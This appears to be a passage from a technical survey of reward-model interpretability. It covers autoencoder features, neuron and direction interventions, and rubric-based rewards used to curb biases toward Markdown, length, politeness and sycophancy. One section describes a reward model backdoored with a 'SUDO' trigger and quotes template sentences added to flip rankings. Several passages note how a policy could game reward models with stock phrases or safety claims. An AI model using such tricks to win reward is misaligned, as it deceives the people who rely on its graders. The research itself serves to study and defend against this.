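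Another commenter counted phrases in the training pairs. The string "https://" appeared only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that scored these pairs only by whether the phrase was present would learn a penalty of ln(940/199), or 1.55, for "https://" and 0.33 for "I don't know". The training data therefore explain the direction of both effects. The commenter suggested studying the many pairs in which only the preferred answer contains the phrase. Other features might offset the penalty in those pairs, in which case the reward model is less crude than the test answers suggest.

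The same commenter argued that a chatbot trained on these data would be unlikely to thank itself and then reply "No problem!", so the result may show only that the reward model fails on unfamiliar text. Riggs agreed that this was probably true of the thanks. The finding still matters if a policy reaches such text during training, but it is weak evidence of how the reward model scores ordinary answers. Many of the features the search found looked appropriate, such as those for correct grammar and staying on topic.

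### Removing ten formatting features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used ablation to repair reward models that favour Markdown formatting. GPT-4.1 mini wrote answers in Markdown, then made plain versions by deleting only the markup. Automatic checks left 500 pairs, divided equally among chat, reasoning, mathematics and code, and a manual check of 50 found no change in meaning. Deleting symbols is much less likely to alter meaning than paraphrasing, so these counterfactual pairs isolate the effect of formatting unusually well.

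They ran both versions through the reward model and encoded its activations with autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the underlying language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer's dictionary has 131,072 features. For feature $j$ and pair $i$, let $d_{ij}$ be the feature's average strength over the Markdown answer minus its average over the plain one. The feature's score is

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon},$$

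where $\bar\mu_j$ is the mean of $d_{ij}$ over the pairs and $\bar\sigma_j$ is its spread, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Of two features with a rescaled mean of 0.6, one with a spread of 0.1 scores about 6 and one with a spread of 0.4 scores about 1.5. The criterion therefore favours features that respond to Markdown in nearly every pair over features that respond strongly in a few.

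Sun and colleagues selected the ten highest-scoring features from the first ten layers. The autoencoders reproduced the reward model's activations much less accurately in later layers, presumably because training on preferences had changed those layers most. To score an answer, the repaired reward model encodes its activations with the autoencoder, sets the ten features to zero, and passes the decoded result to the next layer. This adds 10–15% overhead to scoring and requires no retraining.

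They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard comparisons. The table shows their results averaged over the six models. In the last row, they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every answer's activations.

| Intervention | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
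| Ten features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% |

The repair made the reward models less dependent on style but no better at spotting errors. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 7.3 points on average, and by between 3.4 and 10.3 points for individual models. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy comparisons, where formatting had been helping the models choose correctly. Accuracy also fell slightly on the normal comparisons, which are the best test of whether the models got better at judging content because both answers have the same style.

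It also left much of the dependence in place, since the difference between easy and hard accuracy only shrank from about 42 points to about 30. Length probably explains part of the remaining difference, because the elaborate answers in RM-Bench are longer as well as more heavily formatted, and the ten features were chosen only for Markdown.

Features found on one reward model had more erratic effects on others. On the Tulu 3 reward model, switching off the ten features found on a Skywork model raised hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but cut easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. The model therefore went from favouring elaborate answers to slightly favouring plain ones. Accuracy on normal comparisons fell by ten points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Tulu model had also used these features to judge clarity or structure.

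Two of the features show why this could happen. One is active on section headings and code blocks, mostly in software documentation, and the other on the symbols that mark comments in program code. Both respond to formatting, but they may also help a reward model assess code. Zeroing ten such features raised accuracy on code for five of the six models and lowered it for one, so this overlap did little harm here.

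The features' names would have been a poor guide. A language model had described one as marking "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but the passages on which it was most active all contained double asterisks, the Markdown code for bold type.

Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure for politeness. They added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and code comparisons, which lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The drop amounts to nine comparisons and the recovery to ten. There is no score for the model with these features suppressed on the original answers, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from ignoring politeness.

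### Errors that the autoencoder introduces

An autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly. If $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $e$ the error, then $h = \hat h + e$. In *SteerRM*, the next layer receives

$$h' = \hat h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j w_j = h - e - \sum_{j \in S} z_j w_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of ablated features and $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The intervention therefore removes two things, the chosen features and everything the autoencoder failed to capture. Subtracting only the feature terms from $h$ would keep the error in place and give a cleaner test.

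The reconstruction error can be substantial. When Sun and colleagues replaced a reward model's activations with their reconstructions, without ablating anything, the score changed by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, depending on which of the first ten layers they replaced. A reward gap of 0.65 corresponds to winning 66% of comparisons. Much of the change may be the same for both answers in a pair and cancel out, but the RM-Bench results include no reconstruction-only run to check this. The drop of about one point on the normal comparisons could therefore come from either the reconstruction error or the ablation.

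*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) offers a better control, along with evidence that reconstruction does matter. Its subject is reward models that rank a pair correctly and then reverse the ranking after a change that should make no difference. The researchers produced such reversals in three ways:

- GPT-4o reworded the words that most affected the score, in up to 15 rounds, until the ranking reversed.
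- A template added a warning to the better answer ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and an endorsement to the worse one ("This response is helpful and safe").
- The word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt given to a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when it saw that word.

On harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, rewording reversed 41% of the rankings that a leading Skywork model had got right, and the added sentences reversed 36%. The added sentences do not clearly preserve meaning, since a reader might reasonably take a warning seriously. But adding a claim that an answer is safe does not make the answer safer, and a policy could easily learn to add such a claim.

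To undo the reversals, the researchers found the 200 autoencoder features whose average activation rose most in the altered texts and set them almost exactly to zero. As a control, they did the same with 200 features picked at random. The table gives the share of reversed rankings that each method restored in the deliberately corrupted reward model.

| Alteration | 200 selected features | 200 random features |
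|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Added warning and endorsement | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% |

The selected features clearly carry the trigger word's effect. For rewording, switching off the selected features restored a third of the rankings, which would have looked like a modest success without the random control, but switching off random features worked about as well. This is probably because the rewording stopped as soon as the ranking reversed, leaving the two answers with nearly equal scores, so almost any disturbance could switch them back.

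On another model, built on Qwen3 4B, the ablation cut accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to between 58% and 60%. The researchers had selected features separately for two datasets and two kinds of alteration, and the loss was almost the same each time. This suggests that reconstruction, rather than the removal of particular features, caused most of the loss, although the selections may overlap, which could also make the losses similar.

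The most effective repair in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* avoids this problem. It leaves the activations unchanged and adds a learned weighted sum of all the autoencoder's features to the final score. On the Skywork model, it restored 81% of the rankings reversed by added sentences while keeping 96% of the unaltered ones correct, but it restored only 21% of those reversed by rewording. On the corrupted model, it restored 92% of the rankings reversed by added sentences, compared with 75% for a correction of the same form trained on ordinary activations. Much of the benefit therefore came from training a correction on examples of the reversals, and less from the sparse features.

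The researchers also trained a classifier to detect altered pairs. It recognised GPT-4o's rewordings 95% of the time using autoencoder features, compared with 51% using ordinary activations. When Claude did the rewording, accuracy with the autoencoder features fell to 73%, so those features partly reflected GPT-4o's style.

### Neurons and single directions

Reconstruction error disappears if researchers alter the network's own neurons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* does this with a method called CIRM. Over 500 examples from RewardBench, it measures how closely each neuron's activation at the end of the answer follows five surface cues: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and words copied from the prompt. It then fixes the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, so that they are the same for every answer.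 Writing $m$ for these neurons and $m^*$ for the medians, the comparison between two answers becomes

$$r(x, y_1, m^*) - r(x, y_2, m^*).$$

In causal terms, this is a controlled direct effect, the effect of the answer on the reward with one causal path blocked. Setting neurons to their medians gave better benchmark results than setting them to zero, perhaps because zero can be an unusual value for a neuron and later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

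CIRM fixed 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and 0.085% in another. On RM-Bench, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for the first model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the second. CIRM largely avoids the usual loss on easy comparisons, partly because it changes so few neurons. A plain length penalty gave both models higher overall accuracy than CIRM did.

In the second model, the neurons may not have accounted for much of the length bias. When the model labelled new preference pairs, it chose the longer answer 63.2% of the time without CIRM and 63.4% with it. A chatbot trained on the CIRM labels still did slightly better on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers, with a length-adjusted win rate of 39.5% instead of 37.8%. That gain can't be due to less length bias in the labels, because CIRM didn't reduce it.

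The method selects neurons that correlate with a cue, and *SteerRM* selects features that respond to one. Neither first checks whether the reward depends on them. Riggs and Brinkmann worked in the opposite order, finding features that affect the reward and then examining what they respond to. A repair must target neurons or features that both respond to the cue and affect the reward, because changing a neuron that tracks length won't reduce length bias if the neuron has no influence on the score.

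Most of the 100 features that responded best to Markdown in *SteerRM* were in layers 1 to 3, and most of CIRM's neurons were also in early layers. This makes sense for surface cues that a network can detect from a few neighbouring characters. It also means that altering these features or neurons can affect everything the later layers compute.

Fein and colleagues intervened at the other end of the network, on the final activation $h$ just before the score. Having found a direction $p$ for a bias by subtracting averages, they removed the part of the activation that lies along it:

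$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the final activation, $r = w \cdot h$. Removing the direction $p$ from the activation changes the score to $r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. The correction is a fixed multiple of $p \cdot h$, which measures how strongly an answer registers along the direction. With $\alpha = 1$, the removal is complete. In that case, if a long answer measures 3 along the direction and each unit adds 0.2 to the score, the correction subtracts 0.6.

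For length, the table shows how often each reward model scored a correct mathematical solution, either short or padded, above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Short solution, before → after | Padded solution, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
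| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

The correction restored most of the accuracy that the newer models had lost to padding, except in Skywork-Llama-8B. The DeBERTa model's 83.7% accuracy had come almost entirely from its preference for long answers, and without that preference it did no better than chance at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones.

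The same method nearly eliminated the penalty for expressing uncertainty, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. Sun and colleagues had concluded that effective correction requires sparse features, because subtracting their average-difference vector reduced reward models' accuracy almost to chance. Fein and colleagues' results count against that conclusion. The comparison in *SteerRM* was weak because it subtracted the same vector from every answer, formatted or not. Fein and colleagues remove only as much of the direction as each answer contains, and they do so at a point where no later layers can magnify the disturbance.

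The correction also worked for best-of-64 selection on new mathematics questions, where it brought the correlation between reward and length close to zero. The average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved by 3.6 points, while the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. In those four, reward was already only weakly correlated with length, so the correction had little to improve.

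Removing a direction completely can remove useful behavior along with the bias. In one test, answers ended with a stated confidence of low, medium or high, and Fein and colleagues measured how strongly the confidence each reward model preferred correlated with correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. Skywork-Llama-8B had already been using stated confidence sensibly, with a correlation of 0.35, and the removal lowered it to 0.13.

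### Why sycophancy resisted removal

The method failed for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is…" to questions, followed by a right or wrong suggestion. They then found and removed a direction separating answers that accepted the suggestion from those that did not. The table averages their results over four datasets. Harmful agreement is the share of questions on which the reward model switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one. Helpful agreement is the share on which it switched from a wrong answer to the user's right one.

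| Reward model | Harmful agreement, before → after | Helpful agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |

In every model, helpful agreement fell more than harmful agreement did. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the intervention removed most of the benefit of a correct suggestion but hardly any of the harm from a wrong one. On one dataset, harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%.

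A further test helps explain the difference from length. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final activations to separate two kinds of example, removed the direction it had used, and trained another on what remained. They measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.996 before the removal and 0.509 after it, so a single direction had held nearly all the information. In the smallest Skywork model, the AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so the information about length was spread over several directions. For separating harmful from helpful agreement, the first classifier's AUC was only between 0.49 and 0.77, depending on the model.

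The networks evidently have a direction for agreeing with the user, but no clear direction for agreeing with a user who is wrong. To represent the second, a reward model would need to combine agreement with a judgement of whether the user is right. Raters often have good reason to prefer agreement, so it would be a mistake to remove the reward for it entirely, even if that were easy.

The features for conceding error that Riggs and Brinkmann found look easier to suppress. They respond to stock phrases such as "I stand corrected". A developer could suppress the reward for these phrases, but this would leave the reward for agreement unchanged, so the policy would still be rewarded for expressing agreement in different words.

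### Reward models with visible weights

In the methods above, researchers infer a feature's effect by disturbing a finished network. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds a reward model, called SARM, in which the effect is visible from the start. The researchers first train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, using only the activation at the end of each sentence in the hope of capturing the meaning of whole passages. They then discard the later layers, attach the autoencoder's encoder to what is left, and compute the reward as

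$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i z_i.$$

Training on preference pairs sets the weights $w_i$ and adjusts the layers below the encoder, but leaves the encoder fixed. Setting $w_i$ to zero changes an answer's score by exactly $w_i z_i$, so it has no effect on answers in which the feature is inactive. Nothing is reconstructed, so attribution involves no reconstruction error or other approximation. When the researchers changed the weights of some safety features, rewards shifted as intended on a targeted dataset and barely moved on the original data.

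A feature affects SARM's choice between two answers only when one answer activates it more strongly. For example, a feature that GPT-4o described as responding to technical and analytical content, such as calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.0008. Training compares two answers to the same prompt, so if both contain calculations that activate the feature equally, it adds the same amount to each score and cancels out. The positive weight therefore doesn't mean that the reward model favours mathematics over other subjects. SARM's preference for answer A over answer B is the sum of $w_i\,(z_i^A - z_i^B)$ over all features, so a list of the largest weights can't fully explain it.

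SAFER ranks a reward model's features by how much their activity differs between chosen and rejected answers. It does not change the reward model's design, so the ranking shows how features correlate with the labels, not how much weight they have in the reward. SAFER also uses the safety-related features to decide which training pairs to corrupt or clean. Retraining on the altered pairs tests whether those pairs affect the reward, which the ranking alone cannot test.

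### When a feature tracks something else

Two of the three passages published for SARM's calculation feature end with a boxed final answer. The feature might respond to calculation, as its name suggests, or equally to the end of a solution.

The 2026 work on reward-informed sparse autoencoders describes one such problem, the solution-completeness confound. Its high-reward answers were longer than its low-reward ones and may also have been more likely to reach a conclusion. If so, any feature that detects the conclusion will separate the two groups, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

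The effect can be strong. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of finished solutions and 10% of unfinished ones, regardless of how good the reasoning is. If 95% of high-reward answers are finished but only 45% of low-reward ones are, the feature will be active on 86% of high-reward answers and 46% of low-reward ones. A researcher who saw only these last two figures might well name the feature "sound reasoning". Among finished solutions alone, it would be active on 90% of both groups, and the apparent link with reasoning would disappear.

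Ablation would not expose the mistake. If the reward model does reward finished solutions, setting the feature to zero lowers the scores of the high-reward answers more than those of the low-reward ones, as it would if the feature represented sound reasoning. The ablation shows that the reward depends on the feature, but the researcher chose the feature's name by comparing texts. To find out which of the two the feature represents, a researcher would need to test whether it activates on finished solutions with flawed reasoning and on sound solutions that stop before the last line.

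## Judging features against a human-written rubric

After naming a feature correctly, researchers still have to decide whether the reward should depend on it. People can do this by hand for a few dozen features, but a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model may have tens of thousands. In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) adapted short guidelines, or relevance rubrics, from earlier work and had a language model apply them to every feature.

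Wu and colleagues call a feature unintended if developers don't want a classifier to use it. This category is wider than spurious features because it also includes sensitive ones, such as a job applicant's gender, that may predict the labels well but that developers have legal or ethical reasons to exclude. They tested the method on detecting toxic requests, diagnosing respiratory illness from doctor-patient conversations, and reward modelling, where the classifier predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

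### How a language model sorts the features

The features come from the middle layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot. The autoencoder has 65,536 features and allows only 20 to be active at once. Wu and colleagues first trained it on about 711,000 general prompts, then continued training it on each task's own data, which for reward modelling was the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Many features from the first stage are never active on the task data, so the second stage trains them to represent what the active features miss.

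GPT-4o-mini then judges each feature in several steps:

1. It reads the ten text spans on which the feature is most active, each at most 32 tokens long, and summarises what they have in common. If it sees no pattern, it answers "Cannot Tell".
2. In a separate conversation, it checks whether the summary fits the spans.
3. It reads the summary, the spans and the guideline, and answers "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature could help to judge the task.

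A feature counts as unintended if it has a clear meaning and its rating is anything other than "Yes". "Probably" seems the right rating for numbered steps, which help in a recipe but make a letter of condolence worse, yet this strict rule would exclude them everywhere. An appendix to the same paper gives a looser rule that excludes only features rated below "Probably". The choice between the two rules could affect many features.

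The rule keeps features that nobody can interpret, which are rated "Cannot Tell", although they may be just as spurious as features with an obvious meaning. It also keeps everything in the activation that the autoencoder fails to capture.

### What the helpfulness guideline lets through

The guideline for reward modelling draws on OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. A feature is relevant if it indicates that the chatbot does at least one of the following:

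- writes clearly and politely
- answers challenging questions, for example in programming or mathematics
- takes account of international differences, such as what "football" means
- asks for clarification when a question is confusing
- avoids overly long or rambling answers
- knows about the world.

The guideline also excludes features that come from the user's query. The table shows five verdicts that Wu and colleagues discuss.

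| Summary of the feature | Examples from its text spans | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility or uncertainty | "Maybe you", "It could be" | Yes |
| Diverse cultural items | A Japanese mayonnaise, a *Diablo II* upgrade, Tina Turner's autobiography | Yes |
| Numerical values and conversions | "3.5 rounded up is" | Yes |
| General user queries | "I'm thinking of getting", "Should I get" | No |
| The phrase "over the" | "busy over the", "evolved over the" | No |

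The last verdict is easy to accept, since "over the" can appear in good and bad answers alike. The "Yes" verdicts are more doubtful.

Politeness shows the problem most clearly. The cheerful opening in the egg example would probably activate a feature for polite language, and so would the "Thank you. No problem!" that raised scores in Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model. Both would pass the rubric, because a guideline that accepts every feature related to politeness also accepts stock phrases that a policy could add to any answer. It still makes sense to include politeness when judging a whole answer, as OpenAI did.

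A verdict of "Yes" also doesn't specify whether a feature should raise or lower the score. The judge decides whether a feature could be used to assess helpfulness. A feature for rambling would pass because rambling is a fault, but if raters had preferred rambling answers, the classifier could learn to reward it. The judge also accepted a feature for uncertainty, which the guideline doesn't mention, and the classifier may reward or penalise "It could be" depending on the data. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models penalised hedges even in wrong answers, a fault that this filter wouldn't correct.

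### Short spans and changing relevance

The cultural feature shows how much the judge's answer can depend on the summary it is given. The feature's ten spans also include "two hours after giving the infant iron-containing", "model name, for example the 901" and "a message like 'The bear ate the gummy", none of which is a cultural reference. Several of the ten introduce a specific name or example with a word such as "called" or "like", so the feature may respond to naming an item rather than to worldly knowledge. The judge might well have answered differently if given that description. Riggs and Brinkmann similarly found features active on titles and famous names that affected the reward for no clear reason.

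Checking the summary against the same ten spans can't show which description is right, because both fit most of them. Even the descriptions that passed Movva and colleagues' harder test, on new pairs, matched their features only roughly, so a summary that has passed only the easier check deserves some caution.

Some properties can't be seen in a 32-token span. For a feature that tracks the length of the whole answer, the judge would see ten unremarkable fragments from late in long answers, and would either find no pattern or describe an accidental one. A feature for repetition has the same problem if the earlier occurrence lies outside the span. The guideline lists long and rambling answers as a fault, but the judge mostly lacks the evidence to recognise a feature related to them.

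Each feature also gets one verdict for all prompts, even when the right verdict depends on the prompt. Saying "It could be" suits a question about unexplained symptoms, which is the subject of one of the spans, but would be a fault in an answer to "What is 7 × 8?" In Community Alignment, raters penalised mentions of sustainability because they were usually off topic. Either verdict on a sustainability feature would be wrong for some prompts.

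In a linear classifier, as in SARM, a feature can't count for some prompts and not others. That would require terms that combine features of the query with features of the answer, and a weighted sum has none. Excluding query features doesn't help with this, but it probably does little harm, because whatever the two answers share largely cancels out.

Wu and colleagues used a single judge and did not compare its verdicts with people's. Such a comparison would need to account for chance agreement. If two judges each answered "Yes" for a random 10% of features, they would still agree on whether to answer "Yes" for 82% of them, because neither would answer "Yes" for most features. The wording of the instructions may also matter. The toxicity and diagnosis prompts include the instruction to be as objective as possible, but the helpfulness prompt has "as subjective as possible", presumably by mistake.

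### Removing the unintended features

The reward model in this work is a logistic regression on activations from a frozen Mistral-7B. It multiplies an activation $x$ by a weight vector $\theta$ and converts the result to a probability.

The first step subtracts the unintended features from the activation. If $U$ is the set of these features, $w_c$ the direction of feature $c$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot w_c)$ its strength, the classifier receives

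$$x_+ = x - \sum_{c \in U} \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot w_c)\, w_c.$$

Unlike the ablation in *SteerRM*, this subtraction adds no reconstruction error.

Subtraction may not be enough if the classifier can recover the same information from features that remain. A company that deletes gender from job applications still has the applicants' first names. The second step therefore adds a penalty during training:

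$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(y, f(x_+)) + \kappa \sum_{c \in U} |\theta \cdot w_c|.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. One unit of feature $c$ adds $\theta \cdot w_c$ to the classifier's score, so the penalty discourages weight vectors that let an unintended feature raise or lower the score.

Suppose an unintended feature has the direction $w = (1, 0)$ in two dimensions, and a similar but permitted feature has the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A classifier with $\theta = v$ gives the permitted feature a score of 1, but it also gives the unintended feature a score of $\theta \cdot w = 0.6$, so it incurs a penalty of $0.6\kappa$. Changing the weights to $(0, 0.8)$ removes the penalty by reducing the unintended feature's score to 0, while the permitted feature still scores 0.64.

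The penalty depends on features with related meanings having overlapping directions. Wu and colleagues base this on earlier findings that language models represent meaning roughly additively. But features can occur together in the data without having similar directions. If long answers usually contain bullet points and the directions for the two features are perpendicular, a penalty on length doesn't stop the classifier from using bullet points as a substitute.

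A more direct approach would penalise the covariance between each unintended feature and the classifier's output. Wu and colleagues reject this because features are active so rarely. If a feature is active in a share $p$ of texts, estimating its average strength when active to within a tenth of a standard deviation, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$n = \frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1.96}{0.1}\right)^2$$

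texts. For $p = 0.01$, that is 38,416. The objection is decisive for the medical dataset, which has 529 conversations. It is weaker for HH-RLHF, which has about 160,000 pairs, though a feature active in one text in a thousand would require 384,160 texts.

### Results on RewardBench

Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on HH-RLHF and tested it on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench. If a cue predicts raters' choices only in HH-RLHF, ignoring it should raise accuracy on RewardBench. The table gives averages over six runs.

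| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking Mistral-7B which answer is better | 59.03% |
| The same, with reasoning first | 60.82% |
| Classifier without regularisation | 67.26% |
| Early stopping | 69.01% |
| Early stopping and a penalty on the size of the weights | 69.20% |
| Early stopping and spectral regularisation | 71.47% |
| Subtracting unintended features only | 67.54% |
| Subtraction and penalty, autoencoder not adapted to the task | 70.90% |
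| Subtraction and penalty | 72.44% |

The full method does best, but subtraction contributes little by itself. Subtraction alone reaches 67.54% accuracy, which is 0.28 points above the classifier without regularisation but 1.47 points below early stopping. Early stopping is the fairer comparison because the method also stops training early. Adding the penalty raises accuracy by 4.90 points. The pattern is similar for toxic requests, where subtraction alone does no better than early stopping and the full method does much better. The classifier may be using related features in place of the subtracted ones, as Wu and colleagues expected. Another possible explanation is that the penalty helps for a reason unrelated to the judge's verdicts.

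A control with randomly chosen features, like the one in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, could distinguish these explanations, but Wu and colleagues did not run one.

The geometry makes the second explanation plausible. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can be linearly independent. If the unintended features include that many independent directions, every nonzero weight vector has a nonzero dot product with at least one of them, and the penalty shrinks the weights in general. For a random unit vector $w$ in this space, $|\theta \cdot w|$ averages about 0.012 times the length of the weight vector $\theta$. A penalty on thousands of random features would therefore act much like a penalty on the length of $\theta$, which is a standard way to prevent overfitting.

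Two of the baselines already penalise something close to that length. For a classifier with a single weight vector, the spectral norm is the vector's length, so spectral regularisation and the ordinary weight penalty should be nearly the same. Yet their results differ by 2.27 points, presumably because the penalties differ in form and strength. This gap is more than twice the 0.97 points by which the full method beats the better of the two. The judge's verdicts may still matter, but a run with the same number of random features and equally careful tuning would be much stronger evidence.

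The 0.97-point lead amounts to about 29 of the 2,985 pairs. It is large compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.54 points), but those figures cover only differences in training. A different set of test pairs could change the gap. Better accuracy also isn't evidence of which cues the classifier stopped using. Testing it on counterfactual pairs for length or politeness would be more informative.

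The experiment tests how well a simple reward model generalises to new comparisons. It gives no direct evidence on over-optimisation, because Wu and colleagues did not train a policy against this classifier.

### Choosing training data with the same verdicts

Developers can also use a relevance rubric to decide what to add to the training data. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, uses such a rubric to find relevant features that a dataset lacks. Its method, FAC Synthesis, is named after feature activation coverage, the share of relevant features in a large reference collection that are also active somewhere in the dataset.

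Suppose GPT-4o-mini judges that 500 of the features active in the reference collection are relevant, and the dataset activates 300 of them. Coverage is 60%, and 200 features are missing. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few examples from its description. The autoencoder identifies one example that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. The language model then uses this contrast to write more examples, and the researchers keep those that activate the feature above a threshold.

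On reward modelling, the resulting classifiers reached an average accuracy of 76.22%, compared with 72.75% for Magpie, the best rival method for generating data, and 71.21% for the full set of human-labelled data. Magpie's lead over the human data indicates that synthetic data can improve accuracy somewhat without a relevance rubric. The 3.47-point lead over Magpie is therefore a fairer measure of what the method adds than the lead over the human data, though the method differs from Magpie in more than its use of the rubric.

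In a more controlled test on toxic requests, Li and colleagues always generated 200 examples but varied the share of missing features they covered. Performance rose with coverage, so the variety of features mattered even with the amount of data fixed. Testing whether relevance also matters would require a comparison with examples covering an equal number of features that the judge had rejected.

Li and colleagues also report that the verdicts were largely consistent with human judgements, and they tested the method's robustness by introducing errors into the labels and summaries. This is better support than the 2025 work had. However, the examples in the main part of the paper come from toxicity detection, where relevance is often obvious. One feature responds to questions about whom to rob, another to requests for help with cheating on a test, and a third only to the word "According". People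 and a language model could easily agree on these and still disagree about features related to uncertainty or politeness.

The judge's mistakes also have different consequences in the two methods. If the judge wrongly accepts a feature, FAC Synthesis wastes some examples on it, whereas Wu and colleagues' classifier can keep using a spurious cue. If the judge wrongly rejects a feature, FAC Synthesis adds no new examples for it, but the classifier loses useful information. A rubric accurate enough to choose data may therefore be too crude to decide which features a reward model can use.

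### Starting from a constitution

Developers can also decide what is relevant before fitting a reward model. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, began with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the chatbot should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 separately scored items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's scores:

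$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y).$$

This is a rubric reward whose weights are fitted to preferences rather than set by hand. Only listed items can enter the sum, so the list also serves as a relevance rubric.

Each item must measure a single behaviour, and a higher score must always mean more of it. Excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are therefore separate items, because both ends of a single scale would be bad and no weight could penalise both. To check consistency, Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score the same responses repeatedly, and editing agents reworded items that it applied inconsistently or wrongly. They then tested the new wording on other responses. Repeated scoring resembles a check on agreement between judges, but a grader can be consistent and still misunderstand an item.

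The first version of the sycophancy item looked for signs such as praise in the answer, but praise may be deserved. In the revised version, the grader requests a new answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores how much the chatbot's judgement changes. For example, a user may say "I really like this essay" and get a rating of 4 out of 5. If the rating is still 4 without that sentence, the praise was probably sincere, whereas a rating of 2 suggests sycophancy. This comparison helps separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement, which Fein and colleagues' method could not do. It also makes relevance depend on the prompt, but every score requires extra answers.

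Many items, such as those about rare kinds of harm, rarely distinguished between answers in the experiments. The researchers kept 89, mostly items whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no property present in 10% of answers. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate answers on these items and ranked the same answers guided by the constitution. For each model, the researchers then found the item weights that best predicted its rankings.

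### A weight with the wrong sign

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma produced both the scores and the rankings, so the positive weight means that it tended to rank an answer higher when it had scored that answer as more sycophantic, with the other 88 scores equal. Giving a model written principles therefore did not guarantee that its preferences would follow them. The positive weight could also come from something that often accompanies sycophancy but that the list doesn't measure well, such as warmth.

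In an ordinary reward model, this incentive would be hard to find. Here it was a single weight that Gaebler and colleagues could change. They made the weight increasingly negative, selected the highest-scoring candidate answer for each prompt, and trained the chatbots to imitate the selected answers. They then had each chatbot rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three chatbots. It also shrank for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores are noisy, so a more sycophantic answer sometimes gets the better score.

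The researchers also refitted the reward so that desirable behaviours could only have weights of zero or above, and undesirable ones zero or below. They left the two items on political argument unconstrained, since neither direction is right for everyone. The data could then determine how much each behaviour mattered, but not whether it was good or bad. The constraints specify that direction, which a "Yes" from Wu and colleagues' judge does not. The main results were similar with the constraints.

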